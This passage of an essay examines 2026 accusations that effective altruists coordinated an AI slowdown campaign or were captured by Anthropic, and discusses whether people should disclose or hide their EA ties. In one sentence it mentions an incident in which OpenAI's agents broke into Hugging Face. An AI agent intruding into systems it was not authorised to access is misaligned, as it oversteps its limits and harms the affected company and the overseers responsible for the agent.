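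Rao (2026), a blogger with many friends in the community, makes the best case for looking beyond membership. *EA Safety* uses the term "EA formation" for a network that extends through philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. Because EA has no formal membership, Rao asks who has been "formed by a recognizable complex of ideas and methods". Rao complains that such people readily attach probabilities to outcomes but seldom doubt the framework behind those probabilities, such as its assumptions about what has value or who is entitled to set priorities.

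This is a fair claim about influence, because a person who dropped the EA label after FTX may reason as before. But it is hard to tell who falls outside Rao's formation. A civil servant who learned to estimate disaster risk while working in insurance might seem to belong to it. Even if thousands of people share a way of thinking, that doesn't show that anyone tells them what to do.

### The charge of a coordinated campaign

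The most detailed claim that effective altruists coordinated the push for an AI slowdown is in Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. According to Wang, effective altruists exploited the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* from AI company staff, and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

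Much of the evidence concerns the letter, which 1,300 employees signed. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organisational support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at EA Global in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Steven Adler, another of Guidelight's leaders, donated to a political action committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode.

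Wang traced these ties through public sources such as LinkedIn, donation records and the organisations' own websites. The ties are good evidence of association, but some are weaker than they look. For example, Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund dissolved in 2022, about two years before Hedley became a director at Longview.

Shared funders would also be common in this field even without a conspiracy. If 60% of AI safety organisations received money from the same large funder, a reporter who picked five organisations at random would have about a 91% chance of finding at least two that shared it. Such a finding would therefore be very weak evidence that the five had agreed on anything.

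Wang also points to Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended bill on the same day. Anthropic is the second-largest source of Lieu's campaign money and the largest source of Obernolte's. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to congressional candidates, so these totals come from employees and political action committees. People connected with Anthropic evidently wanted access to these politicians or liked their views, but the donations aren't evidence that anyone asked for the bills. The incident itself gave both men a reason to act.

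Some coordination certainly took place, since collecting 1,300 signatures requires it, and the letter's organisers disclosed which groups had helped. Unions and trade associations organise in the same way. Wang's larger claim needs different evidence, such as messages in which people planned how to use an incident before it happened, or a grant that required its recipient to join the campaign. Wang would also have to address the simpler explanation that people who had worried about AI for years heard the same alarming news in the same week. Ties among the organisers can't explain why so many employees of competing companies agreed to sign.

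### The charge of industry capture

Other critics accuse EA of being too soft on AI companies. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to these companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead instead.

Anthropic's close ties to EA are easy to document. They include Karnofsky's job and marriage, and early investments by EA donors. In 2025 Robinson, while running CEA, was also a trustee of the body that Anthropic set up to oversee the company.

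These ties give EA organisations a motive to go easy on Anthropic, but they don't show that the organisations do so. Some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents also come from EA, and EA Forum users have criticised the company's leaders at length. But people risk little by writing forum posts, so it matters more whether EA-funded groups support binding limits that Anthropic opposes.

The same evidence bears on Wang's accusation. The two accusations can be combined into the claim that effective altruists inside and outside Anthropic are campaigning together for a slowdown on terms that suit the company. If that were true, one would expect EA-linked groups to back the limits Anthropic likes and avoid the ones it doesn't. If they often disagree with Anthropic and with one another about specific laws, both accusations become less credible.

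Williams's complaint about handing the future to AI concerns beliefs, so evidence about money can't settle it. The memo's author made a similar complaint about "possible machine minds over Americans". Some people in EA do want more work on the welfare of AI systems. But a person can think it wrong to mistreat an AI, if it can suffer, and still want humans to stay in charge, just as a person can oppose factory farming without wanting to give animals political power. Researchers could ask EAs directly in surveys whether they would accept AI replacing humanity.

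### Silence, denial and criticism

People whose links with EA have become a liability can respond in several ways. Critics tend to call all of these responses distancing, though some are much more honest than others.

| Response | Invented example | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioning EA | A researcher publishes a test for AI models and leaves out how she entered the field | When the tie matters to the judgement, or someone asks about it |
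| Denying a tie | A director whose salary comes from Coefficient Giving tells a reporter that his group has no connection with EA | Whenever the tie exists |
| Criticising EA | A former member argues that EA groups defer too much to their funders | When the critic hides their own past in EA or doesn't believe the criticism |

In 2010, when Dario Amodei was a graduate student in physics, he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, *My donation for 2009*, about giving $10,000 to VillageReach, a charity that improves the delivery of vaccines. He called GiveWell "the single most useful resource" he had found for deciding where to donate. He compared VillageReach with a tuberculosis charity on cost per death averted, then preferred VillageReach because fewer steps in its work could go wrong. He thought the choice deserved as much effort as buying a $10,000 item for himself. Toby Ord joined the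 discussion in the comments.

This is recognisably how EAs think about charity, though he wrote it more than a year before EA's founders voted on the name. GiveWell (2012) recorded a conversation with Amodei, Paul Christiano and six others. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and he advised Open Philanthropy while sharing a house with Karnofsky.

More recently, he has told interviewers that he isn't a member of EA, according to Curi and Caputo. Scribner found that neither he nor his sister Daniela had ever identified as an effective altruist. This is compatible with the previous two paragraphs, because a donor can use EA's methods without identifying as an effective altruist. According to a photo caption in the AFP report, he "now denies any link", but the article itself reports only that he distances himself. A denial of any link would be false, but the reported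 interviews don't show that he made one.

Amodei hasn't disowned the ideas about giving. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that in a January 2026 essay he called the view that philanthropy is inevitably fraudulent or useless "cynical and nihilistic". The memo overstated his role by placing him at the foundation of the movement. He was an early donor and adviser, but nothing in these records shows him founding or running an EA organisation.

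His colleagues' statements are harder to defend. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she didn't "identify with that terminology", which she called a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles Anthropic trains its models on, said that EA was "not a theme of the organization". An Anthropic employee replied on the EA Forum that these quotations were misleading when read alone. The employee identified as an EA, knew many colleagues who did too, and thought Anthropic was far closer to EA than almost any other large company, though much less close than an actual EA organisation.

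Another forum user defended the statements by arguing that if a lapsed Catholic founded a company with some Catholic investors and staff, the founder could honestly say that it wasn't a Catholic company. That is a good defence of "I am not an EA", but a less convincing one of answers that leave a reader thinking Anthropic has no more to do with EA than any other technology firm. Daniela Amodei later gave a more candid answer, comparing herself to someone whose views overlap with a political ideology but who has no political affiliation.

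### Speaking up and keeping quiet

Criticising EA can harm the critic's own work. *The soul of EA is in trouble* argues that many people in AI safety have moved from leaving EA in the background to disparaging it. Informed listeners know EA shaped some of AI safety's concerns, above all extinction. If someone from that tradition tells them EA is foolish, they may conclude these concerns are foolish too.

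This is a reason to avoid gratuitous insults, which the speaker may not believe, but it shouldn't deter honest criticism. A researcher who thinks EA's leaders handled FTX badly can say so and still explain why AI might be dangerous. If the field punished such remarks, some of the criticism it receives would be justified.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill calls for openness and objects to brand management, in which fear for EA's reputation decides what people say. Hiding ties to EA can harm the group even when it is sensible for each person. Suppose that 1,000 people have ties to EA and ten of them have been involved in scandals. If everyone is open, 1% of the people the public associates with EA have been involved in scandals. If 950 of the others hide their ties, the public knows of only 50 people, and the share rises to 20% even though no one has behaved worse.

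The case for staying silent about ties to EA is strongest for people with little power. A junior civil servant who mentions EA may lose a job under the present administration, and the benefit to the movement would be tiny. Many ties are also irrelevant to a person's work. An engineer who secures a company's servers needn't explain where she donates. Journalists may search old posts for the most embarrassing sentence. A public reply can also draw attention to an attack that most people would otherwise never have noticed.

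In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) observed in October that much of EA was staying quiet while the administration and the press singled it out. Olvera, a former diplomat, spoke up for EA's work on malaria, lead poisoning and housing, and called the people who put the chance of extinction above 50% a "loud minority". Olvera also suspects that many of them privately think the chance is lower and express certainty to spur action. This is one person's impression from conversations, but if it is right, their lack of candour about the risk would harm AI safety more than any silence about EA, because officials need to be able to trust the field's estimates.

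*The soul of EA is in trouble* warns that organisations which play down their deepest concerns to win allies may eventually stop acting on them. Its author had met people who completed an AI safety course but did not seem to know that anyone worried about human extinction. One commenter thought status was the most likely cause of this drift, since people outside EA give more credit for fashionable work on AI than for trying to prevent extinction.

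The case for openness is much stronger for leaders and for anyone whose judgement depends on the tie. Someone who advises Congress on regulating Anthropic should disclose a grant from Anthropic's employees, even if nobody asks. An executive could say, for example, that he gave through GiveWell and that many of his colleagues are effective altruists, but that he isn't one and takes no orders from EA. That would leave a hostile reporter less to uncover.

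### Does a separate name protect the field?

A group's name affects people who don't look further. A student choosing a course, or a congressional aide with ten minutes to read a briefing, may never ask who paid for it. If an AI safety group has no interest in comparing causes, a name without "EA" also describes its work more accurately.

Disavowing EA offers little protection against someone determined to find a connection. Guidelight and Encode don't have EA in their names, but Wang linked both to it. Less than a year after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Scribner described it as an "EA-linked organization" and gave both names. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* says that many effective altruists renounced the name after FTX but that "the ideas endure", and counts $1.25 billion from six EA-aligned grant-makers in 2025. Anthropic's leaders had distanced themselves from EA for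 years, but the memo's author still made Dario Amodei the face of it.

Separate funding would help more, because it would make the charge of dependence less true. But the history and the disagreement over policy would remain public. According to Olvera, many people who work on AI risks would now rather not be called "AI safety" either. If officials object to slowing AI down, they can attack a new name too.

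A more serious danger for AI safety is that the attacks turn it into a partisan issue. Lieu and Obernolte belong to different parties, and Forlini reports fears that the campaign against EA could break up the agreement forming between the parties on AI rules. Republicans may find it easier to support those rules if people with no ties to EA argue for them, or if the argument rests on tests of AI models that a sceptical official can have someone else repeat.
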